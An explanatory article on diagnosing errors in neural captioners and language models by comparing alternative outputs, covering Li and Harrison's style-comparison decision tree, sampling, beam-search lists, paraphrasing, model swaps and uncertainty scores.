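# Using alternative generated outputs to explain the errors of neural models

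## What it means to explain an error by showing other outputs

An image captioner is a program that writes a sentence about a picture. In 2021, one such program received a photograph of a cyclist and wrote that a man in a helmet "rides a bike on a bike". It had also received five short descriptions of parts of the picture from a separate network, one of which read "a bike on a bike".

It looks as if the nonsense came in with the description. But the captioner also received a numerical encoding of the whole picture and an instruction to be humorous, and either could have had a part in the mistake. One way to find out more is to get a second caption of the same photograph from the same program, changing only the style, say from humorous to romantic. If the doubled bike turns up again, the humorous style is probably not the cause, and suspicion moves to the things both captions had in common.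 Those include the encoding and the descriptions, which a change of style cannot separate, though the wording helps: a phrase that stands word for word in a description most likely came from there. If the doubled bike disappears, the case is murkier. The humorous style may have caused it, or the description may still be at fault and the romantic caption just happened not to copy it. (The program's real romantic caption is of this awkward kind. The doubled bike is gone and a motorcycle has appeared.)

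The idea of explaining errors this way comes from *A Self-Explainable Stylish Image Captioning Framework via Multi-References* (Li and Harrison, 2021), which proposed comparing a bad caption with other captions of the same picture, using a fixed set of rules about which words they share. Because captions are ordinary sentences, a person with no training in computer science can read the evidence. Most earlier methods for explaining captioners instead picked out the parts of the input, or the units inside the network, that contributed most to a caption.

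An *input feature* is one separable part of what a model receives, such as the encoding, a description or the style. An *alternative output* is another output that the same system gives, or could have given, for the same case. A *faulty feature* is an input feature that causes the error because its content is wrong, missing or misleading. A *diagnosis* is a claim that a named feature, or something other than the features, caused a given error. A diagnosis can convince people even if it is wrong about what produced the output.

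### The captioner and its three inputs

The picture encoding comes from ResNeXt, an image-recognition network. *Engaging Image Captioning via Personality* (Shuster, Humeau and colleagues, 2018) had already used it for captioning, in a version trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. ResNeXt turns a photograph into a list of 2,048 numbers, plus a list of the same length for each cell of a 7-by-7 grid.

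The five descriptions come from *DenseCap* (Johnson, Karpathy and Fei-Fei, 2015), a network that proposes boxes around parts of a picture, scores each box, and writes a short phrase for each box it keeps. It learned from about 77,000 pictures in which people had described regions with phrases such as "red light". Each phrase comes from the contents of its own box, and nothing checks the phrases against one another. The five for the bicycle photograph include "a man riding a bicycle", which is a good description.

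The last input is the style. Shuster and colleagues chose 215 personality traits ("sweet", "skeptical", "anxious") and had crowdworkers comment on photographs in character, which produced a dataset of 241,858 captions. Their best system picks a ready-made caption instead of composing one, and its choices for the same photograph can differ greatly depending on the trait. For one plate of food, the sweet caption describes the sandwich as lovely. In the anxious caption the speaker worries about getting sick, and in the arrogant one the speaker boasts of making better food and never mentions a sandwich. An output like the arrogant caption gives little evidence about how well the system recognised the picture.

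A bad description is easier to spot than a bad encoding, because people can read the description but can't interpret the encoding's 2,048 numbers. Faults in the encoding are visible only through the captions, so alternative outputs are most useful for diagnosing them.

Li and Harrison built the captioner in two versions:

- **3M** has two parallel branches, one for the encoding and one for the descriptions. Each branch picks out what is relevant to the next word, and the network adds the two results together. The style accompanies every word.
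- **2MT** starts from a large pre-trained transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It adapts the input format of *Oscar* (2020), which combines a caption's words, the names of detected objects and features of image regions. In 2MT the descriptions and the name of the style replace the object names, and the ResNeXt encoding replaces the region features.

3M is the older of the two. Li and Harrison (2021) introduced it mainly as a better captioner and only briefly mentioned using it to explain errors. They trained one version on the 215 personalities and another on a smaller dataset with only a humorous and a romantic style. The bicycle caption comes from the two-style version.

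### How a caption counts as wrong

To find thousands of errors, researchers need a score that a computer can calculate. They compare each caption with one or more *references*, which are correct outputs that people wrote for the same case. Each test picture in the personality dataset has five references, all written in the one trait that Shuster and colleagues assigned to it.

BLEU-1, a score borrowed from machine translation, is the share of the output's words that also occur in the references, with a penalty for short outputs. A repeated word counts at most as many times as it occurs in any one reference. Take the five-word output "a bike on a bike" and the reference "a man on a bike". Both occurrences of "a" count, "on" counts, and "bike" counts once because the reference has it once, so the score is 4/5, or 0.8. If an output of length c is shorter than a reference of length r, the score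 is multiplied by exp(1 − r/c). Both words of the output "a bike" occur in the reference, but the penalty lowers its score from 1 to exp(1 − 5/2), about 0.22.

The example also shows a flaw in the score, which is 0.8 for an absurd phrase but zero for "someone rides his new bicycle", which may be a fair description of the same picture. *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (2026) reviews earlier studies and describes the agreement between such word-overlap scores and human judgment of image captions as weak. The agreement should be even weaker for captions written in a particular style, because many different captions can be acceptable, as when an anxious person describes a rock.

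3M averages 43.0 and 2MT 41.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. When Li and Harrison trained a model without the style input, the average fell to 34.0. A model without the ResNeXt encoding reached 43.2, slightly above the full 3M, although it used a smaller vocabulary and did worse on some other scores. The encoding and the descriptions both derive from the same photograph, and by this measure the descriptions can largely replace the encoding. That overlap makes it harder to tell which one caused an error.

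For their diagnoses, Li and Harrison treated a caption as possibly erroneous if its BLEU-1 score fell below the test set median. For 3M, this flagged 4,982 of 9,981 captions. About half the captions fall below the median however good the captioner is, so the flagged captions must include some with little wrong with them.

### Where an error can come from

Li and Harrison (2021), in *Error Causal inference for Multi-Fusion models*, first ask whether the input features are responsible for a bad output and, if so, which one. This order is sensible because the error could have other causes.

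It is the most likely one when a captioner, like this one, relies on networks that other people trained for other purposes. Li and Harrison attributed the doubled bike to the input text, "and not the model itself". But the model seems partly responsible, because it also had a correct description and an encoding of the picture and still used the bad phrase.

The fault may therefore lie in how the model combines its features. It can combine sound features badly or give a poor feature too much weight. Li and Harrison call these fusion errors and attribute most of 3M's bad captions to them, whereas they trace most of 2MT's to a single feature.

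*Training* is another source of error. A model that has learned from too few examples, or from unbalanced ones, may write bad captions from good inputs. Li and Harrison suspect that 3M had learned some of the 215 styles poorly. Their method reports such a case as a style error, even though the style label may be correct. If a user asks for an anxious caption, the label "anxious" is right, but the model has learned to use it badly. The distinction matters because a bad description needs replacing, while a badly learned style needs more training.

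The caption also depends on *decoding*, the procedure that turns the model's word probabilities into a finished sentence. 3M uses beam search, extending five partial captions word by word and keeping the highest-scoring ones. It also penalizes repeated words and endings such as "the". The bicycle caption still repeats "bike" in "a bike on a bike" and breaks off at "to win the". The repeated phrase does not explain this second fault.

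Decoding errors are easy to confuse with errors that have other causes. For a picture of a rock wall, 3M's anxious caption stopped mid-sentence, at "but i'm", while its captions in other styles were complete and some named the rock. Li and Harrison first concluded that they had set the maximum caption length too low, but in a later paper they concluded that the model had failed to interpret a correct visual feature in combination with the anxious style. The caption was the same in both papers, and the other captions were compatible with both explanations. Raising the limit and generating the caption again would have helped considerably to decide between them.

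Finally, the *reference* may be wrong and the output fine. No study has established how often this happens in Li and Harrison's captions, but related work suggests that it is common among apparent failures. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and used a later human relabelling to check the original labels. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong, compared with 61% for the images that all 66 classifiers got "wrong". Selecting cases where models do badly therefore also selects cases where the reference is wrong. Taking the captions below the median BLEU-1 score is a much milder selection of the same kind.

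As models get stronger, they make fewer real errors, so a larger share of the errors recorded comes from faulty questions, references or grading. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine answers to benchmark questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked incorrect. Across three benchmarks built from public exercises, the model was at fault in four of 152 cases. In the rest, the question or the reference was defective, or the grading program had rejected a correct answer, for instance because it was in an equivalent algebraic form. In captioning, *VELA* (2025), which introduces an automatic score for long captions, also identifies inaccurate or insufficiently detailed references as the main cause of the score's mistakes.

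### The same question in current models

Li and Harrison's captioner dates from 2021, and few people would build one that way now. A current vision-language model typically takes a written prompt and the picture as a sequence of encoded patches. A language model may also receive documents that a search program has retrieved. These input features differ from the captioner's, but when the output is wrong, we can still ask which of them, if any, was responsible.

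*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an error similar to the bicycle example. A model correctly counts three waterlilies in a picture when asked how many there are, but describes four when told to describe the *four* waterlilies. The correct count is an alternative output, and it shows that the model could get the number from the picture. The false number in the prompt is a faulty feature. The way the model combines prompt and picture also contributes to the error, because disabling a few of its attention heads (components that move information between positions in the input) removes most such errors. In the three models tested, this reduced the share of answers that repeated the prompt's false number from 42–64% to 1–10%. Both diagnoses are correct, and which one is more useful depends on whether one can change the prompt or the model.

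Copying from the wrong input seems to be a common error. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) reports on four models that were given a picture with a contradictory caption and asked to report the content of one of them. Most of the wrong answers gave the content of the other.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer a way to separate misleading evidence from bad weighting. They gave models a text passage and an image that supported different answers, for instance a passage about a grey sky and a photograph of a blue one. They then modelled the preference between the answers as

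s = β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V + π

Here s is the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's answer. e_T and e_V are the evidence from text and image, which the researchers measured by giving the model one source at a time, and π is the model's preference when it has neither. The weights β_T and β_V are how much each source counts when both are present; a weight of 1 means that the source counts as much as it does alone. A faulty feature would show up in e, and a fault in combining the sources would show up in β. The researchers fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was degraded. When both were degraded, the formula accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in three of four models and 69% in the fourth. It also showed that a model can follow the text while giving the image more weight, because the passage supplies stronger evidence, so seeing which input a model followed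 is not enough to show that its weighting is at fault.

A finding about how a model weights its sources on one task does not necessarily carry over to another. Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, made either the text or the image harder to read and measured how far each model shifted towards the other. On arithmetic problems, five of six models shifted more when the text was degraded. On charts paired with contradictory reports, all six shifted more when the chart was degraded, as did GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash.

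When the feature is a retrieved document, it may be sound even though the answer is wrong. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) examines models that answer wrongly even though the relevant evidence is available to them. When a system searches several times before answering, a bad document from an early search may cause an error only later. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted faults at known steps of three-step searches and tested whether diagnostic methods could find them. For faults at the second or third step, a language model acting as judge and a method based on repairing individual steps each located the right step in only 25% to 48% of the failures.

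## Producing alternatives by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed

The probability of a generated output y, p(y | x, θ, τ), depends on the input features x, the model's learned parameters θ and the decoding procedure τ. The only ways to get an alternative output are therefore to change part of x, change θ, change τ, take a runner-up from the search, or repeat a procedure that involves chance.

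When a feature is the same in every alternative, the alternatives alone cannot show whether an error comes from that feature or from the model. For example, if the doubled bike appears in every style, trying more styles will not show whether the model received bad inputs or handled good ones badly. Finding out requires changing the encoding or the descriptions, or giving the same ones to another model.

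| What changes | What stays fixed | What the comparison can expose |
|---|---|---|
| A control, such as the style | The other features, the model, the decoding | An error that depends on the control |
| The random draws | All features, the model, the decoding settings | Whether the error is regular or occasional |
| The place in a beam-search list | All features, the model, the search | Outputs that the model scores almost as high |
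| The wording of the input | Its meaning, the model, the decoding | An error that depends on the phrasing |
| The model | All features and, ideally, the decoding | Whether the same features allow a correct output |

Li and Harrison's captioner uses beam search, which is deterministic, so any difference between its captions of the same photograph in two styles comes from the style. If it picked words at random, the captions would differ even without a change of style, so one would need several captions for each style.

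### Sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the text so far. *Sampling* draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step instead of drawing one at random, so it should always give the same output for the same input, though the output can occasionally vary because graphics processors can group and order the same arithmetic differently from one run to the next.

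Most systems adjust the probabilities before they draw a token. A *temperature* T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, a temperature of 0.7 lowers the 0.2 to about 0.12. *Top-k* sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and *top-p* sampling only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. An output that contains a token excluded at that position will never appear, however many samples one takes.

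If an alternative has probability p, it appears at least once in n independent samples with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An alternative with a probability of 0.1 has a 41% chance of appearing at least once in five samples, 65% in ten and 96% in thirty. With a probability of 0.01, it has only a 26% chance of appearing in thirty samples, and a 95% chance requires 299. Ten samples without a correct answer are therefore weak evidence that the model cannot produce one.

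Sampling repeatedly from the same input cannot identify a faulty feature, because the input never changes, but it does show how consistent the error is. If one answer in ten is wrong, the same input also produced nine correct answers, so the randomness of sampling explains at least part of the error. If thirty answers out of thirty are wrong, the cause is more stable and could be an input feature or the model itself.

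Chance also gets in the way when one changes something else and takes a single sample before and after. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured how large this problem can be. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 different prompts and 100 runs for each combination. They then split the variation in the scores into parts for model m, prompt p, their interaction and the individual run r:

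Y_mpr = μ + α_m + β_p + (αβ)_mp + ε_mpr

The choice of model accounted for 51% of the variance in the number of ideas per answer, repeated runs for 34% and the prompt for 4%. If two different prompts were each run once, a difference in the number of ideas would therefore usually be mostly chance. For the originality of the ideas, the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance and repeated runs for 11%. Some prompts told the model to adopt a creative persona or to avoid generic ideas, so the 36% does not estimate the effect of rewording alone.

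The interaction between prompt and model accounted for another 12% of the variance in originality, so the effect of a prompt depended on the model. Changing one thing at a time can miss such effects. If a caption goes wrong only when an anxious style is combined with a cluttered picture, changing either one will fix the caption, and someone who changes only one will see it as the sole cause.

### Beam search and its near-duplicates

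Beam search looks for outputs with a high total probability while keeping only a fixed number K of partial outputs, the *beam*:

1. Start with the K most probable first tokens.
2. Extend each partial output with its K most probable next tokens, which gives K × K candidates.
3. Score each candidate by adding the logarithm of the new token's probability to the score of the partial output it extends.
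4. Keep the K best candidates, drop the rest, and go back to step 2 until the outputs are complete.

The complete outputs, ranked by score, form an *n-best list*. A program normally shows only the top one, so the rest are alternatives available without extra computation.

Unfortunately they tend to be very similar. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation*, illustrate this with a beam of two that holds the partial sentences "he" and "it". Say that "he" has a probability of 0.6 and "it" 0.4, and that the next step gives these candidates:

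| Candidate | Probability | Score (log) | Rank among its siblings | Score with penalty, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he is | 0.30 | −1.20 | 1 | −2.20 |
| he has | 0.24 | −1.43 | 2 | −3.43 |
| it is | 0.22 | −1.51 | 1 | −2.51 |
| it has | 0.12 | −2.12 | 2 | −4.12 |

Ordinary beam search keeps "he is" and "he has" and loses every sentence that starts with "it", although "it is" was almost as probable as "he has". At later steps too, variants that differ from the leading candidate in a word or two can all outscore the best candidate with a different opening. *Mutual Information and Diverse Decoding Improve Neural Machine Translation* (Li and Jurafsky, 2016) describes lists of translations that differ mostly in punctuation or small changes of word form.

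A list of captions from one beam search can mislead diagnosis because it looks like agreement. If all five captions in the list contain "a bike on a bike", they may all extend the same partial caption, in which case the repetition adds little to what the top caption already showed.

Li and Jurafsky's remedy was to subtract a penalty from each candidate's score:

Ŝ = S − γk′

Here k′ is the candidate's rank among its siblings (the candidates that extend the same partial output), and γ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the search now keeps "he is" and "it is", as it would with any γ above about 0.09.

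They measured variety by dividing the number of distinct words in a list by the total number of words. In English–German translation, the penalty raised this ratio from 0.54% to 0.95%. The lists held about 2,500 candidates for an average sentence, so even the improved ones were very repetitive. Li and colleagues tested the same penalty in conversation, where it made the most difference for long replies. Their variety score rose from 0.009 to 0.049, while the score for short replies rose from 0.079 to 0.101.

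Both experiments used the recurrent networks of the time, and both counted different words, although outputs with different words can have the same content. A penalised list also no longer follows the model's own ranking, so one should compute an entry's probability without the penalty before treating that entry as a close runner-up.

### How much of the probability a list covers

A varied list of outputs can still leave out most of what the model might have produced. How much it leaves out depends on the task. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) trained the same kind of network to translate and to correct grammar. In grammar correction, the single best output held 40% of the probability on average, and the ten outputs of a beam search held more than half of it for about 75% of the sentences in a standard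 test set. In translation, beam lists reached half the probability for only a tiny fraction of sentences, even with beams of up to 1,000.

Coverage was low mainly because a sentence has many good translations, while a wrong verb ending has few good corrections. The more the human references for a sentence differed, the less probability the 100 best outputs covered, with a rank correlation of −0.53 for English–German translation. Beam search contributed little to the low coverage. Stahlberg and colleagues also ran a much slower search designed to find the 100 most probable outputs exactly, and in all but one test setting this added less than 0.001 to the probability covered. Beam search may still miss the single most probable output, which is a search error.

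Captions are probably closer to translations in this respect, particularly if they have to sound sweet or anxious. If so, the absence of an alternative from a captioner's list means little. It means more in grammar correction, where the list covers much of what the model could have written.

By contrast, current language models often put most of the probability for a short factual answer on a few strings. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) took ten samples for each of 2,000 trivia questions from a small model, Gemma 3 4B. Between 30% and 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one when answers were two to four tokens long, compared with about 17% when they were eight tokens or longer.

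A beam list never contains the same string twice, though it may well contain "Paris" and "Paris, France". Fadeeva and colleagues used such lists to estimate how far a model's answer differs in meaning from the alternatives, weighting each alternative by its probability. They proved that a list of M outputs gives a smaller expected squared error than M samples whenever it covers more than

1 − 1/(2√M)

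of the probability. For M = 10 the threshold is 84%, and 22.7% of the trivia questions met it. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, beam lists can also do better below the threshold, and in the experiments they often did. The advantage faded at about seven tokens.

Repeated samples are still useful because how often an answer recurs gives an estimate of its probability. When a commercial service does not disclose the probabilities, which the weighted beam list requires, this frequency is the only estimate available.

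### Rephrasing the input

Rewording a question is supposed to change only its phrasing, so it matters whether the meaning actually stays the same. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini write the paraphrases and discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. To check meaning, they had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether both versions asked for exactly the same information, and used a separate program to test whether each version implied the other. People then checked about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and judged that 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset, asked the same thing.

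The researchers put the questions to 13 models, using deterministic decoding so that random sampling would not cause differences. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, even though many individual answers changed. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 answered 52% of the original questions correctly. A majority vote over all the wordings of each question gave almost the same accuracy. Yet for 16% of the questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the majority grade, and for 31%, at least two wordings received different grades. Across all models and datasets, these two figures reached 23% and 47%.

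Faghih and colleagues also found that a model that gets a question wrong often gets some paraphrase of it right. They infer that the model has the knowledge but does not retrieve it reliably. This is a reasonable diagnosis for many cases, but a single success is weak evidence, because the more wordings one tries, the more likely the model is to guess right once.

Deterministic decoding can also make the effect of wording look larger than it is. If two answers have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a tiny shift can reverse their order, and greedy decoding shows only that the answer has changed. Sampling several answers for each wording would show how small the shift was. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) describes a measure for this design. It represents each answer as a vector that reflects its meaning, and splits the total variance of these vectors into the variance between wordings and the average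 variance within a wording. Dividing the variance between wordings by the total gives the share of the variation that wording accounts for.

Such a split is meaningful only if the versions differ in nothing else that matters. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists what must stay constant: the task or grading rubric, any inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method. If a paraphrase also asks for a brief answer and the model gets the question wrong, the cause may be the missing reasoning rather than the new wording.

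### Changing the model

Giving the same features to another model is one way around the limit on fixed features. If the second model produces a correct output, the features contained enough information to produce it, and the first model's error is at least partly due to how it handled them. If both models make the same error, the result is harder to interpret, because the features may be faulty, the models may share a weakness, or the reference may be wrong.

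Models that resemble each other are likely to share weaknesses. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, sometimes with long identical passages. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the results fell into two clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the similarity figures lack a proper baseline. The original study compared them with figures for pairs of texts that had no topic, vocabulary or format in common, and it did not measure how similar people's answers to the same requests would be. This is a strong objection to calling the models unusually uniform, but the shared passages are a problem for diagnosis even without a human baseline, because outputs that repeat the same phrases are not independent evidence.

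Switching to another product also tends to change several things at once. Haase and colleagues left every model on its provider's default settings, so their figure for the effect of model choice also includes the effect of differences in decoding. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested 38 models and found that some vary their answers more than others even under the same sampling settings. Ten samples from one model may therefore cover a much narrower range of answers than ten from another.

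### Varying the wording, the model and the decoding in turn

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, bring three of these methods together. For each question they produce five outputs by rewording, five by changing the model and five by repeated decoding, and measure the *disagreement* in each set, meaning the spread of meanings among its outputs. A program puts two outputs in the same cluster if each implies the other. The disagreement is the entropy of the clusters:

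U = −Σ p̂(c) log p̂(c)

The sum runs over the clusters, and p̂(c) is the probability of the outputs in cluster c divided by the probability of all outputs in the set. If all five outputs mean the same, U is 0. If five equally probable outputs split three to two, it is 0.67. The formula is the same for all three sources, but the outputs and their probabilities differ:

- For input ambiguity, U_input, the outputs answer five paraphrases xᵏ of the question, with probabilities p(yᵏ | xᵏ, θ, τ). The model stays the same and decoding is greedy.
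- For knowledge gaps, U_knowledge, they come from five versions θᵐ of the model, with probabilities p(yᵐ | x, θᵐ, τ). The question stays the same and decoding is again greedy. Each version is the same base model with a small set of extra weights, trained on the same data from a different random start.
- For decoding randomness, U_dec, they are five samples yⁿ with probabilities p(yⁿ | x, θ, τ). Question and model stay the same, and the main results use a temperature of 0.7.

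Taparia and colleagues then tested how well each score predicts wrong answers. The figures below give the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. TriviaQA contains factual questions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Dataset and model | U_input | U_knowledge | U_dec |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
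| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

On factual questions, disagreement between wordings and between samples both gave useful warnings, and wording mattered more for the larger model. The knowledge score was useless on these questions, probably because the five versions shared a base model and training data. If the base model never learned a fact, all five probably lack it and may well give the same wrong answer, so the gap does not vary between them.

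The name "input ambiguity" has a similar problem. One of the paper's examples asks about Walter Matthau's first movie, which could mean his first credited role or his earliest appearance on screen. A good paraphrase preserves that ambiguity, so all five versions of the question will contain it. The score measures sensitivity to wording, which Faghih and colleagues also found in carefully checked questions. Testing for ambiguity would require varying the meaning, for instance with clarified questions that each spell out one reading.

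The decoding score also has a technical weakness, because it counts probability twice. Sampling already produces probable answers more often, and the formula then weights each sample by its probability. If an answer with a probability of 0.8 appears four times and one with a probability of 0.2 appears once, the common answer gets 94% of the weight instead of 80%, and the disagreement falls from 0.50 to 0.22.

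None of the scores worked well on mathematics, and for Gemma two of them were lower for wrong answers than for correct ones. Taparia and colleagues suggest that the models confidently followed wrong lines of reasoning. But the grading may also explain part of the result, because the paper defines a correct answer in two ways, one based on overlapping words and one on mutual implication, and neither suits a number at the end of a long solution.

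Taparia and colleagues compared decoding strategies and found that sampling predicted errors much better than greedy decoding or beam search. This seems to contradict Fadeeva and colleagues, but the two teams used beam search differently. Taparia and colleagues ran it five times with different random seeds, which should return the same top output every time and leave no disagreement to measure. Fadeeva and colleagues ran it once and compared the ten outputs it returned.

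The three scores overlap, as Taparia and colleagues acknowledge, so one cannot add them or read them as shares of the total. An ambiguous question, for example, may also make the samples more varied. Even so, the scores for wording and decoding are more informative together than separately. On TriviaQA, 83% of answers were wrong when both were high and 17% when both were low. Some errors in the low group may resemble the Matthau error, in which Gemma 3 27B consistently named *The Gangster* but the reference answer was *The Kentuckian*.

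## Comparing captions in several styles to find the faulty input

A person can compare two or three captions of a photograph by reading them. Li and Harrison had nearly 5,000 low-scoring captions from each version of their captioner, so they wrote a procedure that imitates how a person might reason about them. For each faulty caption, it identifies two possible sources of the error.

### From a bad caption to two suspects

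The procedure has seven steps:

1. Take a caption whose BLEU-1 score is below the test set median.
2. Choose the five styles with the highest BLEU-1 scores, on the assumption that the model has learned these styles well.
3. Generate a caption of the same picture in each of these styles, with the same encoding and descriptions.
4. Turn the faulty caption, the new captions, the five descriptions and the five references into sets of words, leaving out *stopwords* (very common words such as "the" and "on").
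5. Put the faulty caption through a decision tree, which leads to an outcome from A to F.
6. Put the new captions through the same questions, which leads to an outcome from 1 to 6.
7. Look up the pair of outcomes in a table.

The tree contains five questions about shared words:

- Does the caption contain words from the descriptions?
- If so, do these words help, in that the references contain them too?
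- If the caption has no words from the descriptions, did the encoding or the style contribute anything that matches the references?
- If the words from the descriptions help, do the descriptions also add noise?
- If the words from the descriptions do harm, did the encoding or the style still contribute something useful?

Li and Harrison explain the purpose of each question and give examples of the outcomes. Together these suggest the following reading:

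| Faulty caption | Other captions | Words taken from the descriptions | Other words that match the references |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes, and most are in the references | Not relevant |
| B | 2 | Yes, but most are not in the references | Not relevant |
| C | 3 | Yes, but none are in the references | Yes |
| D | 4 | Yes, but none are in the references | No |
| E | 5 | No | Yes |
| F | 6 | No | No |

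The second table gives the suspects, with the main one first. The asterisks mark four cells that conflict with the paper's own text.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | style, other | style, other | style, other | encoding, other* | style, other | encoding, other |
| **B** | style, descriptions | descriptions, other | style, descriptions | descriptions, other | style, descriptions | encoding, descriptions |
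| **C** | style, descriptions | descriptions, other | encoding, other | descriptions, other | descriptions, style* | encoding, descriptions |
| **D** | style, descriptions | descriptions, other | descriptions, style* | descriptions, other | descriptions, style* | encoding, descriptions |
| **E** | style, other | descriptions, other | style, encoding | descriptions, other | style, other | encoding, other |
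| **F** | style, other | style, descriptions | style, descriptions | style, descriptions | style, encoding | style, encoding |

Much of this follows common sense. In column 1, the style is always the main suspect, because the same descriptions worked well with the other styles. In column 6, the encoding is nearly always the main suspect, because even the well-learned styles produced nothing that matches. The descriptions are the main suspect mostly where their words appeared in the captions but not in the references.

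"Other" covers causes outside the three features, such as a bias in the model or the dataset. It appears in 19 of the 36 cells but never as the main suspect, because Li and Harrison add it only when they have no second feature to suspect. The procedure therefore always points first to a feature, even though they attribute most of 3M's bad captions to the way the model combines its features. They report an accuracy of 64% for 3M and 84% for 2MT, measured against labels from their separate method of removing inputs.

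### The rock wall

The first of the two published cases is the rock wall that 3M captioned in the anxious style. All five descriptions mention rock, but the caption reads "i don't know what i'm looking at, but i'm" and stops there. Li and Harrison print four captions in other styles. In the mystical one, the speaker wonders how many rocks have been there, and in the whimsical and energetic ones, the speaker wants to climb the rock. The empathetic one expresses pity for the people who have to live in the area and doesn't mention rock.

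Removing stopwords from the anxious caption leaves little more than "know" and "looking". Neither word occurs in the descriptions, so the outcome is E or F. The other captions contain "rock", which occurs in the descriptions. If the references contain it too, the outcome for these captions is 1. In both E-1 and F-1, the main suspect is style and the second is "other".

Li and Harrison read the captions themselves and also blamed the combination with the anxious style. They add that someone who saw only the anxious caption might have blamed the visual features.

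But anyone who also read the descriptions would already know that the input mentioned rock. The other captions do show that 3M can turn this input into complete, sensible sentences, so the fault does not affect every style. They are also some evidence against Li and Harrison's earlier explanation, a limit on caption length. The empathetic caption is complete at 13 words, while the anxious one breaks off after nine. A limit that applied to all styles should have cut off the longer caption too, unless the program counts "don't" and "i'm" as several words each.

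The other captions do not rule out a faulty encoding. Even if the encoding was useless for this picture, 3M could have written all three captions that mention rock by taking the word from the descriptions.

The decision tree also misses the anxious caption's most obvious fault, which is that the sentence is unfinished. A set of words doesn't record their order or whether the sentence is complete, so the tree arrives at "style" because "rock" is missing. It would treat "this rock scares me and i'm" like any other caption that mentions rock.

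### The bike on a bike

In the second case, the cyclist, the five descriptions were "a man riding a bicycle", "a clear blue sky", "a bike on a bike", "a red and white hat" and "the bike is blue". The humorous caption was "a man in a helmet rides a bike on a bike to win the", and the romantic one was "a man on a motorcycle rides a bike to impress his lover". This version of 3M can write in only two styles, so Li and Harrison could not follow the full procedure, which needs five new captions, and interpreted the case by reading the text.

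The tree would have struggled with it anyway. A set contains each word only once, so the humorous caption becomes "man", "helmet", "rides", "bike" and "win", and the doubled bike disappears. What happens next depends on the references:

- Suppose they describe a man on a bike. Both captions share "man" and "bike" with the descriptions and the references, which gives A-1. The main suspect is the style, the one feature that Li and Harrison do not suspect.
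- Suppose they describe a cyclist in a race. "Man" and "bike" now occur in the descriptions but not in the references, which gives D-4. The main suspect is the descriptions.

The captions and the features are identical in both versions, and only the vocabulary of the people who wrote the references has changed.

Li and Harrison first blamed the description without using another caption. When they returned to the case in October 2021, they presented the romantic caption as confirmation that the visual information, especially the descriptions, could be the source of the error.

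The romantic caption also gives the man two vehicles, putting him on a motorcycle while he rides a bike. If the two captions contain the same mistake in different words, the humorous style is unlikely to be its cause. A program that compares words would miss this connection, though a person can see it.

The caption less clearly confirms the suspicion that the description is faulty. "Motorcycle" does not occur in any of the five. The model may have produced the word as a more sensible reading of "a bike on a bike", or the encoding may have suggested a motorcycle.

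### Weaknesses of the comparison

Like BLEU-1, the tree does not match synonyms such as "bicycle" and "bike". It also does not match "riding" with "rides" unless a program first reduces both to a common stem. Even when a word does match, the model may not have copied it. For example, "man" may come from a description, from the encoding or from the many captions about men in the training data.

The comparison also treats anything the references leave out as wrong. Li and Harrison print five references in the exciting style for a picture of a dog at the beach. The references mention the dog, the beach and a ball, but not sand, which appears in one of the descriptions. If a caption took "sand" from that description, the tree would count the word as noise, even though sand is reasonable to mention at a beach.

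Changing the style makes the problem worse, because all five references are in the style of the original caption. Suppose the anxious references for the rock wall were all about the fear of falling and never used the word "rock". The other captions would then get no credit for naming the rock, and the correct descriptions could appear to be the most likely faulty input (cell E-4).

The method also works only on images that have reference captions. Developers can use it to examine a test set, but not to explain a bad caption of a new photograph, which has no references.

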